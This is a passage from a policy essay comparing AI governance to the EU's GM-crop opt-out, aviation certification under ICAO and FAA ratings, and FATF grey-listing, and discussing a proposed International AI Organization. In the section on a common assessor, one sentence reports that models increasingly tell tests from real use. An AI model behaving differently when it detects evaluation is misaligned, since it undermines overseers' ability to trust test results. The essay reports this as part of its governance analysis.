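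The opt-out lets a country refuse an approved crop but not permit an unapproved one. It covers only cultivation, so people in a country with a ban can still import and buy products made from the crop. Since April 2017, a country that grows GM crops has had to take measures near its borders to keep them from contaminating a neighbour that bans them, unless geography makes this unnecessary.

Two court cases about one Italian farmer show the difference the directive made. Giorgio Fidenato planted MON810 maize in 2014 in defiance of an Italian ban, which the government defended on health grounds. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Italy could not ban the crop without a scientific reason, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Italy’s GMO corn ban unlawful, European Union court rules* (2017). By then, Italy had used the new procedure to ban the crop from its territory. When Fidenato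 planted the maize in breach of the new ban, the authorities fined him and ordered him to destroy it.

Italy won this time. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Agriculture* (2026), a press release on the judgment of 5 February, explains that the ban did not restrict the free movement of goods, since businesses could still import products containing the maize and consumers could still buy them. Italy also did not have to justify the ban, because the company had not objected.

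In *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, Geraci regards the judgment as a move from a science-centred model to "negative subsidiarity". But the judgment did not test a ban that a company opposes, and such a ban may be difficult to defend. Truthout's *GM crops an uneasy truce hangs over Europe* points out that the directive allows local restrictions, which makes it harder to argue that a whole country needs a restriction.

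### What countries did with the opt-out

Countries had until 3 October 2015 to request an exclusion for crops that the EU had already approved or was considering. Nineteen of the 28 did so, according to *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs* by the British farmers' union NFU. Seventeen excluded their whole territory, although Germany made an exception for research. Belgium excluded only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom excluded Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

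The opt-out changed little on farms. In 2013, the Commission counted 148,660 hectares of MON810 maize in Spain, Portugal, the Czech Republic, Romania and Slovakia, and none of those five countries opted out. The 19 countries that did opt out had either banned the maize already or had no farmers growing it.

The area planted with GM crops shrank even where governments had not banned them. Anses, the French food safety agency, gives 70,317 hectares for 2024, all of it in Spain and Portugal. Spain's area fell by about half, from 136,962 hectares in 2013 to 69,411 in 2024, without any national ban. Romanian farmers have planted no GM crops since 2015, although their government deliberately kept the option open. The US Department of Agriculture's report on Romania, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025), attributes this to strict tracing requirements, rules on separating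 GM from other crops, and difficulty selling the harvest.

The directive's drafters also expected approvals to become easier once countries could keep GM crops off their own territory, but there is little sign that they have. MON810 is still the only GM crop that EU farmers may grow, according to the department's report on Spain, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025). The opt-out ended a legal conflict over national bans, but it did not lead governments to approve crops for neighbours that wanted them.

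### Why the EU did not extend the opt-out to food and feed

In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for imported GM food and animal feed. The European Parliament's environment committee recommended rejection by 47 votes to 3. Its report, European Parliament (2015), called the plan almost impossible to implement because the EU no longer had border controls on farm goods between its members. A country can enforce a ban on growing GM crops by inspecting fields, but imported soybeans that land in Rotterdam can reach a pig farm in Austria without passing a customs post. Austria would have to bring back border checks to enforce a ban on them.

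The committee also feared for livestock farmers. Imports met more than 60% of the EU's need for plant protein in 2013, and most came from countries where about 90% or more of the soybean area was planted with GM varieties. According to industry figures cited by the European Commission, non-GM soy cost €40 to €100 more per tonne. According to Planet Ark's *European lawmakers reject national bans on GM food, feed imports* (2015), Health Commissioner Vytenis Andriukaitis described a "very paradoxical situation" in which citizens distrusted GM products while farmers depended on them.

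In October 2015 the European Parliament rejected the proposal by 619 votes to 58. Most governments also had doubts about whether national bans would survive a legal challenge and whether they would breach the EU's trade commitments, according to 3tres3's *European Union* (2015). Some members who voted against the proposal were defending the single market, but others were angry that the Commission had offered an opt-out instead of the reform of the approval procedure that its president had promised.

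### Import decisions under the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety applies a similar distinction to countries that do not share a common market. Governments adopted this United Nations treaty in 2000, and it took effect in 2003. More than 170 parties have joined, including the EU and China, but the three countries that brought the WTO case have not.

The protocol's strictest rules cover living GM organisms intended for release into the environment, such as seed. Before the first shipment, the importing country must receive notice and give its consent, normally within 270 days, and silence does not count as consent. The procedure is lighter for grain meant for food, feed or processing. If a country approves a GM crop for its own market and the crop may be exported, it must inform the others within 15 days through an online register, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Each country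 then decides on imports under its own law.

An importing country may refuse an import even when the science is uncertain. It may also consider socio-economic effects that result from harm to biodiversity, if its other international obligations allow this. The protocol prescribes how to assess risks but has no equivalent of EFSA. Each importing country does its own assessment or requires the exporter to do one, so two countries can reach opposite conclusions about the same seed.

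The protocol's compliance committee can advise a country or ask it for a plan to correct a breach, but only the meeting of all the parties can issue a caution. By contrast, a WTO member that wins a case can ask for permission to retaliate with trade measures. The *EC–Biotech* panel declined to interpret the WTO's rules in light of the protocol because not all WTO members had joined it. A country that relies on the protocol to refuse a crop may therefore still lose a trade dispute.

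### Gene-edited plants

The EU has since removed the opt-out for some plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants edited without adding genes from species that could not crossbreed with them. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The regulation exempts them from GM law, so countries cannot use the opt-out against them. Category 2 plants have more complex changes, and the opt-out still applies to them. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1.

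The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, countries can still use the opt-out against all these plants.

The stated reason for the exemption is that category 1 plants carry risks similar to those of ordinary plants. That answers objections about safety, but the 2015 directive was meant for other kinds of objections. A government that opposes gene editing because of patents or the future of small farms will lose its right to refuse these crops, even though nobody has shown its reasons to be wrong. A ban would also be hard to enforce, a problem the regulation acknowledges for the older rules. No laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA, so an inspector would have to rely on paperwork. The regulation requires seed labels and a public database of the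 plants, so farmers can avoid them, but their governments cannot make that decision for them.

### Fields and grain in AI

A decision about AI is like a decision about planting a field when its effects stay in one place and local officials can see what is happening, but like a decision about grain when the model or its output moves into other products and countries.

| Decision | Closer to | Reason |
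|---|---|---|
| Whether police may use live facial recognition | A field | The cameras and most of the people they film are in the country |
| Whether schools or hospitals may use an approved model | A field | Officials can inspect the institution and its contracts |
| Whether to allow a data centre in a district | A field | The land and water are local, although the emissions are not |
| Whether to admit products that contain a foreign model | Grain | Buyers often cannot tell which model is inside |
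| Whether a developer may publish a model's weights | Seed | Anyone who receives the weights can make more copies |

The AI Act already partly follows this division, since it lets countries decide whether to allow the exceptions for facial recognition but lets general-purpose models circulate throughout the EU. The EU could give countries more choice over AI in schools and hospitals without much harm to their neighbours. An opt-out from products containing a certain model would be harder to enforce than the opt-out for grain that the Parliament rejected. EU law requires a label on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM, and laboratories can usually detect GM material. Software seldom has a comparable label, and a retrained and renamed model may be as hard to identify as a gene-edited plant.

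An opt-out that only lets countries be stricter would suit frontier models. No country could permit a model that a common body had found too dangerous to release, but any country could keep an approved model out of its courts or classrooms without endangering others. The shared ban matters most for open-weight models, because a release permitted by one country could expose all the others. The EU can impose this design on its own members, but extending it beyond the EU would need a treaty.

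The rule on border measures would be useful for AI too. A country that allowed face-swapping services, for instance, would have to make them refuse photographs of people who live where such services are illegal. Maize growers can plant a buffer strip, but the operator of a face-swapping service often doesn't know where the person in a photograph lives, so some uses that seem local would still need a common rule.

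The route that depends on a company's silence would probably work less well for AI. Seed companies had little to lose in countries that were never going to plant their maize, whereas an AI developer would be more likely to object to losing a large market. Greens/EFA, the green group in the European Parliament, criticised an earlier draft of the crop directive for giving biotech companies too much influence, because countries would have had to negotiate their exclusion directly with them. A small country facing a frontier AI developer would be in a similar position.

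### A common assessor for AI

No institution does for AI what EFSA does for crops. A GM crop cannot enter the EU market without authorisation, so its developer has to supply data. EFSA then publishes an opinion that applies in all member states. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models, but it started with few staff to do so, and its findings have no legal force outside the EU. National AI safety institutes have mostly tested models by agreement with developers. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises the evidence for many governments but does not determine whether a particular model is safe to release.

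AI models are also harder to review than crops. A maize variety changes little after approval, and its authorisation can last ten years. Developers update AI models within months, and users can retrain open-weight ones. An approval would therefore have to apply to a specific version and expire quickly. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may not predict how a model will behave in use.

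Safety and values are also harder to separate in AI than in GM crops. Toxicologists broadly agree on how to test whether maize harms a rat, but people disagree about whether a chatbot harms a teenager who confides in it every night, partly because they disagree about what a good childhood is. A common assessor would do better to start with dangers that nearly every government wants to avoid, such as AI that helps someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Each country could judge AI companionship and political speech for itself.

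Even a competent assessor may not be trusted. Governments kept voting against GM crops that EFSA had found safe, and critics object that EFSA relies heavily on studies supplied by the companies. In June and July 2025, governments again failed to reach a majority for or against a GM authorisation (European Parliament, 2025). Still, EFSA's opinions made it harder for governments to present other objections as safety concerns. Without a comparable body for AI, rival governments can each call any model they dislike unsafe and any model they sell safe.

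### Whether value grounds are a disguise

Critics suspect that the listed grounds let governments act on fears they can no longer defend scientifically. The US Department of Agriculture blames European attitudes on "consistent fear mongering from anti-biotech groups", as quoted in *USDA* (2021) by the Genetic Literacy Project, a pro-biotechnology website. The critics have some historical support, since several governments first said that MON810 was unsafe and, when that argument failed, obtained the same ban without giving a reason. Others suspect protectionism, since the companies and countries that complained about Europe's rules were mostly foreign.

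Protectionism does not explain the cultivation bans well. The bans stop a country's own farmers from growing genetically modified crops but let foreign farmers keep selling them there. A government that wanted to protect its farmers would do the opposite. Foreign seed companies lose some sales, but they could have objected to the exclusions and did not.

Distrust of the science is a more plausible motive, but the usual reply is that this distrust does not have to matter. People may refuse a safe technology because they prefer small farms or a certain landscape, just as a town may refuse a safe factory. The directive lets them do so without asking a scientist to pretend that the crop is dangerous. That is a good reply as long as the people who make the choice also bear the consequences, but even with crops, some of the consequences fall on others. Fidenato had to obey a ban he opposed. According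 to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that Europe's moratorium had contributed to restrictions in developing countries. In 2002, for example, Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a food shortage, partly for fear of losing exports to Europe.

The suspicion of protectionism is stronger with AI than with crops. A ban on a foreign chatbot removes a competitor, so a country with its own AI industry may benefit commercially from a ban it justifies by its values. A right to refuse without giving reasons is therefore riskier for AI, and the directive's non-discrimination test would matter more. A government that bars a foreign chatbot from its schools on cultural grounds should have to bar a domestic one that gives the same answers.

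## Aviation, money laundering and a proposal to certify countries

EU law gives force to EFSA's opinions on crops. Most countries share no such law, but nearly every government has accepted common standards for aviation and banking. In both fields, an international body writes the standards and reviews how well countries follow them, but other countries' regulators or private companies impose the penalties. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed regulating civilian AI in the same way.

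### Aviation standards and the right to depart from them

Fifty-two governments negotiated the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in late 1944. It gives each state complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so a foreign airline needs permission to run a scheduled service there. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO's council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote on matters such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and accident investigation.

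Article 38 of the convention lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. The state needs no approval, but it must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if an amendment to the standard causes the difference. ICAO then informs the other members. The state may choose a laxer rule, which the EU's opt-out for GM crops does not allow, or a stricter one. Many states notify ICAO late or not at all, so the record of differences is incomplete.

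Under Article 33, however, states must recognise one another's certificates and licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A country with laxer rules may let poorly trained pilots fly at home, but other countries may turn them away. Article 38 also gives states no freedom to deviate over the high seas, where no state is sovereign and every aircraft must follow ICAO's rules of the air.

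ICAO audits its members' aviation authorities and publishes how far each complies. It checks, for example, whether a country has adequate laws and enough qualified inspectors. But it cannot fine a government or ground an airline.

### Mexico's downgrade

The United States provides some of the enforcement that ICAO lacks. Since 1992 its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has rated the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly there or want to. A Category 1 country meets ICAO's standards, while a Category 2 country either lacks the necessary laws or has an authority that falls short in areas such as technical expertise, trained staff or record-keeping, as the FAA (2019) explained when it downgraded Costa Rica. The rating applies to the regulator, so a careful airline can suffer because its government supervises badly.

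The FAA assessed Mexico's aviation authority by video in October 2020 and reviewed the findings with Mexican officials in February 2021, according to *FAA downgrades Mexico safety ratings*. On 25 May the FAA moved the country to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight numbers, so Delta had to remove its code from Aeromexico's flights, although Aeromexico could keep its code on Delta's, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021).

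The Mexican government had objected to the downgrade. It had a lot to lose, because Mexico had been the most common foreign destination for American air travellers the month before (Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance*). American airlines remained free to add flights to Mexico, so the penalty gave them an advantage over Mexican competitors. A foreign government might therefore reasonably question the motive for such a rating, even when the safety findings are sound.

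Mexico returned to Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade. In the meantime, the FAA sent teams of safety experts several times under technical assistance agreements, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Mexico also amended its aviation law. The United States could both penalize Mexico and help it, and Mexico needed the American market. A downgrade would affect a country much less if its airlines seldom flew to the United States.

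### Whether the aviation system works

Trager and colleagues point out that the number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. It is hard to say how much of this improvement ICAO's standards explain, because jet engines, radar and flight simulators also made flying safer. Airlines also had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and destroy their aircraft. An AI developer whose model helps a stranger attack a power grid would not suffer as directly.

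The system also relies on trust in the regulators of the countries that build aircraft. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash. Many other governments followed, and the FAA acted two days after China. China and the others could protect their passengers because they had kept the right to refuse an aircraft from a country with a good rating. A system that certified countries for AI would need to preserve the same right, since a competent regulator can still approve a dangerous AI model.

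### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7, a group of large advanced economies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has about 40 members, but regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 jurisdictions. Among other things, its 40 Recommendations cover how banks identify their customers, when they must report a suspicious payment, and how officials find out who really owns a company. Governments have never put the Recommendations in a treaty, so they are not legally binding.

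FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, in which officials from other countries study a government's laws and visit the country. They separately rate technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws and institutions exist, and effectiveness, meaning whether these achieve 11 intended outcomes. One trigger for further review was having 20 or more technical ratings at the two lowest levels, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

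A country that does not fix its main faults in time goes on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list", officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have agreed to a plan with deadlines. The list had 22 countries in June 2026, including Kenya, Kuwait, Vietnam and Bulgaria (FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026)). In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. The "black list" then contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar.

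Grey-listing does not forbid any transaction. National regulators pass the list on to banks, as the American financial crimes agency did in October when it told institutions to consider FATF's position in their risk policies (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)). A bank may then ask customers in a listed country for more documents, or close their accounts because the extra checks cost more than the business earns. Bankers call these closures de-risking. Banks act to protect themselves, so no government needs the political will to punish anyone.

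### What grey-listing costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, estimated how much foreign money a country loses. They began with quarterly data for 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Their model was

*yᵢₜ* = α*dᵢₜ* + *x*′*ᵢₜ*β + μ*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢₜ*,

where *yᵢₜ* is the capital flowing into country *i* in quarter *t*, as a share of that quarter's GDP. The variable *dᵢₜ* is 1 in the quarters around a listing, from three before to three after, and otherwise 0, so α measures the effect of listing. The term μ*ᵢ* represents the country's usual level of inflows, *x* contains other influences such as American interest rates and the country's credit rating, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

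The difficulty was choosing what to put in *x*, because the data offered 2,842 candidates. Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine learning method that adds a penalty to ordinary regression. In its basic form, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ(*yᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*β)² + λ Σ|β*ⱼ*|.

The first part measures how badly the model fits the data, and the second grows with the size of the coefficients. If a variable barely improves the fit, lasso removes it by setting its coefficient to zero. A larger λ removes more variables.

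Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find variables that predict capital inflows and again to find variables that predict listing. They then ran an ordinary regression with *d* and every variable that either run selected. The second run helps avoid leaving out a variable that affects both listing and inflows. For example, if a falling credit rating makes both a listing and an outflow of investors more likely, omitting the rating would add its effect to the estimated effect of listing.

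They found inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval: 4.6% to 10.5%). In a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that would be about $1.9 billion a quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% to 4% of GDP.

The exact figure is uncertain. Missing data reduced the sample to 81 countries, of which 28 had been listed, and only about 0.7% of the observations were of listings. When Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the sample in three different ways, the estimated decline was between 6.3% and 7.5%. Changing the length of the period around the listing made more difference. The decline was 4.8% with one quarter on either side instead of three, and 8.2% with four. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect.

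In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a later working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated a smaller drop in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation, which probably explains part of the difference. They also compared flows just before and just after publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For the same $100 billion economy, their main range is $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion a quarter, which is still substantial.

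The penalty also continues after the country complies. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered by only 40% to 70% after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slower to rebuild relationships than to end them.

### Reform on paper and in practice

The share of countries that had satisfactorily put the Recommendations into their laws and regulations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). Trager and colleagues cite this rise as evidence that certifying countries can work. But many of the same governments had difficulty prosecuting prominent cross-border cases or stopping criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, and Lagarda and Verastegui do not claim that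 listing reduces it.

Nigeria shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of listing. According to Mondaq, it was on the grey list or its predecessor from 2001 to 2006 and from 2010 to 2013, and returned in 2023. It left again in October 2025. The first listing helped lead to the creation of the permanent Economic and Financial Crimes Commission in 2003. However, *Strengthening Nigeria’s anti-money laundering framework* (2025), a policy brief based partly on interviews with Nigerian lawyers, concludes that grey-listing produces superficial compliance instead of meaningful reform. Nigeria's repeated listings suggest that some reforms did not last, although FATF also raised its standards between them.

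Governments can pass a law much faster than they can train investigators or convict people with political connections. FATF has responded by giving more weight to effectiveness in its current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. An AI certifier would face the same problem. A government could copy another country's licensing law, appoint a regulator with three staff and approve every model companies submitted.

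### An International AI Organization

The proposal by Trager and colleagues concerns frontier AI, although they think governments could extend it to other systems. It has five steps:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries create national regulators and help others to do the same.
2. A group of governments founds an International AI Organization, which works with these regulators to write minimum standards.
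3. The organisation reviews each country and certifies it if it has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them.
4. Participating countries allow the import or sale of AI products only if every country in the AI supply chain has a certificate.
5. They may also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to countries without one.

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the regime and others could join later. Harack (2024) writes in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that the founders would not need a treaty, because each would restrict trade under its own law.

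Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker normally hurts the government that does it, so each government hopes others will act instead. Under this version, a member that wanted to keep buying from an uncertified country would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. If one of the largest markets left, however, others might follow, and the system could collapse.

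| | Aviation | Money laundering | Proposed AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | ICAO | FATF | International AI Organization, with national regulators |
| Who checks countries | ICAO and some national regulators | Officials from other countries | International AI Organization |
| What a failing country loses | New routes, or all access for its airlines | Investment and access to banks | Markets for AI products and possibly chips |
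| Who imposes the loss | Other countries' regulators | Mostly private banks | Other countries' trade authorities |
| Room to differ | Any standard, after notice, except over the high seas | No formal right to depart | Choice of method, but not below the minimum |

### What stays national and why military AI is left out

National regulators would still license developers, inspect them and impose any penalties. Each country could choose its own methods and keep its own rules on matters such as privacy, where values differ. Trager and colleagues would limit the common minimum to subjects on which countries agree, beginning with threats to public safety.

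The proposal gives an example with three kinds of licence, one for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, one for the companies that train them, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. National laws would also impose liability for harm.

This division of labour also protects trade secrets. An international inspector who examined an American laboratory might learn how to copy its model, which might benefit the inspector's home country. If American officials examine it instead, the international organisation needs to know only whether those officials are competent. International nuclear inspectors, by contrast, visit facilities in person.

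The proposal excludes AI that a government builds for its armed forces, its intelligence services or similarly sensitive purposes. Trager and colleagues give three reasons. First, companies build most frontier AI, and in 2022 private investment in AI in the United States was about $47 billion, compared with about $3 billion from the federal government. Second, civilian rules seemed achievable because the leading countries were already discussing them. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so waiting for an agreement on military AI would delay protection from the more immediate danger of civilian AI.

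The Chicago Convention similarly excludes military, customs and police aircraft. Military aircraft are usually easy to distinguish from airliners, but an army and a bank can use the same language model. A company could also train a model under a defence contract and later sell a version to the public. That version would need to meet the civilian standards, but the certifier would not have seen its development. Trager and colleagues hope that civilian standards will influence military systems through shared suppliers and practices.

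### Whether it could press the United States or China

Excluding a country from a market works best when that country has more to lose than the countries excluding it. Mexico's airlines, for example, needed American passengers. But most countries depend on AI models from the United States or China, and a ban on American models would cut them off from many of the best ones. Under the stronger version of the proposal, members that had to choose might well give up their certificates rather than ban American models.

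FATF has had the same difficulty with powerful countries. It has listed large economies, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but never the United States. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies. Congress passed a law to correct this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. A bank that refused to deal with the United States would harm itself more than the United States.

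Trager and colleagues mostly answer this by giving powerful countries reasons to join voluntarily. Their companies would keep access to foreign markets and face fewer conflicting rules, and their own officials would inspect their laboratories. The countries with the most advanced AI industries could have reserved seats on the board, as the leading nuclear countries do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager and colleagues also argue that the great powers share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping dangerous models away from smaller groups that might threaten them. They concede that these powers otherwise have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear weapons.

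These are good reasons for a government that already wants common rules, but they put little pressure on one that does not. The United States had no regulator that the organisation could certify. In July 2026 the industry and the administration seemed close to agreeing on one, modelled on the self-regulatory body that supervises American stockbrokers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. By early December Congress had not passed a law to create a frontier AI regulator.

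The offer to China is weaker still. American export controls on chips already limit China's access to computing power (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)), and China cannot lift them by regulating its developers better. Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary for buying such inputs but not sufficient. China could therefore accept outside review and still receive no chips. To make the offer attractive, the United States would have to promise some access in return, which would conflict with the military reasons for the controls.

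The system would have more influence over middle-sized countries. If the United States and China both founded it, few other countries would be able to stay out. If only one of them did, countries might have to choose between two sets of standards. If neither did, the founders could still regulate what enters their own markets, as the EU already does, but would be unlikely to make their standards universal.

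### Tracing AI through trade

AI is much harder to trace than aircraft or payments. An aircraft has a registration number and has to land somewhere, and a payment passes through banks that know where it came from. But suppose that a factory in a certified country uses a model from an uncertified country to design a brake, write the manual and schedule production. A customs officer could find no trace of the model in the finished car.

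Trager and colleagues compare the problem with timber. Wood from a well-managed forest looks like any other wood, so auditors follow it from company to company and certify each one that handles it. They suggest that developers could similarly mark digital products to show their origin and any changes. They recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development. Their strongest argument is that regulators who trust one another do not each have to trace the whole supply chain. A French official could accept a Korean certificate for a component and examine only what happened afterwards.

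That works for companies that want to comply, but less well when someone has retrained and renamed an open-weight model. A rule covering every product made with AI would mostly produce paperwork and false declarations that nobody could disprove.

A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Governments could require a certificate only for selling frontier models, for offering online access to them, and for selling products whose suppliers have to name the model, such as medical software. A few large developers supply most of these models, and inspectors could check their records. Some ordinary goods designed with the help of uncertified models, such as brakes, would still enter, but the common standards are not meant to prevent that kind of danger.

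Trager and colleagues argue that WTO rules probably allow such trade restrictions, since members may protect safety and their essential security as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A common standard would help a government defend an import ban, because the WTO's agreement on technical rules favours international standards. But that agreement counts a body as international only if it is open to all WTO members, so a small club of AI powers that kept others out would have to defend its standards without that advantage.

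### Whether there is a standard to certify against

Countries cannot certify one another before they agree on what a good regulator does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared rules in places such as the EU, South Korea and Singapore. Almost all covered the same four functions in similar terms but differed in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that defined which models their rules covered, 15 did so by description or by the kind of content the models produce. Only the EU and South Korea used a measurable property of the model. A certifier would therefore find that countries' rules cover similar topics but lack a common standard like the one ICAO has for pilots' licences.

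Later work has developed only parts of the idea. Faveri and colleagues want accredited private bodies to certify AI systems, and governments to recognise one another's certificates through networks that already do this for other products. A careful company could then sell abroad even if its government regulated badly, something a Mexican airline could not fully do in 2022. But a certificate for one product does not cover what else happens in the developer's laboratory, so certifying the country is better suited to dangers that arise before anything is for sale.

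*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes closer to rating countries. It grades their AI governance in tiers, and its criteria include agreements with other countries, joint investigations, decisions against foreign AI providers and conditions on market access. A low grade has no consequences, so for now the grading resembles an ICAO audit without FAA restrictions to back it up.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, identifies a more basic problem, which is that governments have so little technical capacity that they may depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. Komaitis proposes building up many connected centres of expertise, modelled on the separate bodies that manage internet standards and addresses, before creating a central institution. Governments' dependence on companies is also a serious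 problem for certification. If an international body certifies a national regulator that relies on a developer's own tests, the certificate ultimately depends on trusting the developer.

### Keeping pace with the technology

Certification may be too slow for AI. Mexico's case took seven months from the first assessment to the downgrade, and almost three years in all. FATF's current round of evaluations will last longer than the time since ChatGPT's release. Technical standards can also become outdated quickly. The proposal's example of a licensing threshold, 10²⁴ operations, seemed reasonable in 2023, but the EU later set its threshold for the strictest duties at 10²⁵ and California set its own at 10²⁶.

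Trager and colleagues reply that an organisation outside the United Nations could revise its standards more quickly, especially if it were a private body or a partnership between governments and companies. They recommend that governments agree on the structure within six months of a summit, and note that negotiators finished the Chicago Convention in about a month. But those negotiations took place during a world war, when the United States was in an exceptionally strong position, so they are a poor guide to what governments could do now.

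A better reply is that the certifier would not have to review every model. A regulator with skilled staff, access to laboratories and the power to stop a release remains useful when the models change. The certifier could check for these every few years and leave detailed tests to national regulators, who can revise them more often.

The best tests may depend on secret information. If a laboratory discovers how to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the computation threshold should fall, but explaining why to an international committee could help rivals copy the method. Trager and colleagues suggest restricting such information to a few staff who sign confidentiality agreements, or letting a country recommend a standard without fully explaining it. They admit that neither would completely solve the problem. Other governments may be reluctant to accept an unexplained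 rule from the country whose companies lead the industry.

Even standards set quickly would leave a gap in enforcement. Losing market access gives a government a reason to improve over months or years, which suits risks that build up slowly. That pressure comes too late once a developer in an uncertified country has published a dangerous open-weight model. Chip controls might have stopped the developer from training the model, unless it already had enough chips.

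### Whether poorer countries would bear the burden

Rich countries founded FATF, and many of the countries it lists are poor. According to Commonwealth Lawyers, 22 of Africa's 54 states went on the grey list in the fourth round of evaluations, and eight were still on it in February 2026. In early 2024, 12 of the 21 listed jurisdictions were in Sub-Saharan Africa. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* argues that FATF should concentrate on countries that matter to the financial system instead of punishing poor ones that pose little threat to it. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

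AI certification could repeat this pattern. A company in Nairobi might use an American model to answer customers' emails for European firms. Kenya has no frontier developer, but if its regulator failed the review, the company could lose its European clients. The clients' home countries would have imposed that loss on Kenya because of a danger that Kenyan companies did little to create.

Trager and colleagues anticipate some of this. The organisation could monitor companies for a government that cannot afford a specialist regulator, while the government kept the power to punish them. It could also send experts. After ICAO found serious safety problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site. The proposed board would include countries without frontier AI, but reserved seats would give the leading countries more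 influence. If the leading countries wrote the first standards before inviting anyone else, later members could vote only on amendments.

In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on its members, high-income countries, and countries with large financial sectors. It also gave the least developed countries more time to improve before a listing. An AI organisation could similarly require certificates, from the start, only from countries that host large developers or data centres. The company in Nairobi could then use any model from a certified country without waiting for Kenya to build a regulator. If a company later opened a data centre in Kenya big enough to train a frontier model, Kenya would need a certificate before that company could sell the model abroad.

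## Rules made by consent: the Council of Europe treaty and the autonomous weapons talks

A certification system would press countries to meet standards they had not agreed to. Most international law needs their consent, and two negotiations show how this limits binding rules for AI. Governments at the Council of Europe wrote a binding treaty in about two years by leaving the hardest questions to each country. Governments at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without agreeing on any binding rules.

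### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first binding international treaty on AI. Eleven non-member countries, including Canada, Japan and the United States, took part in the talks. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, according to Irish Tech News.

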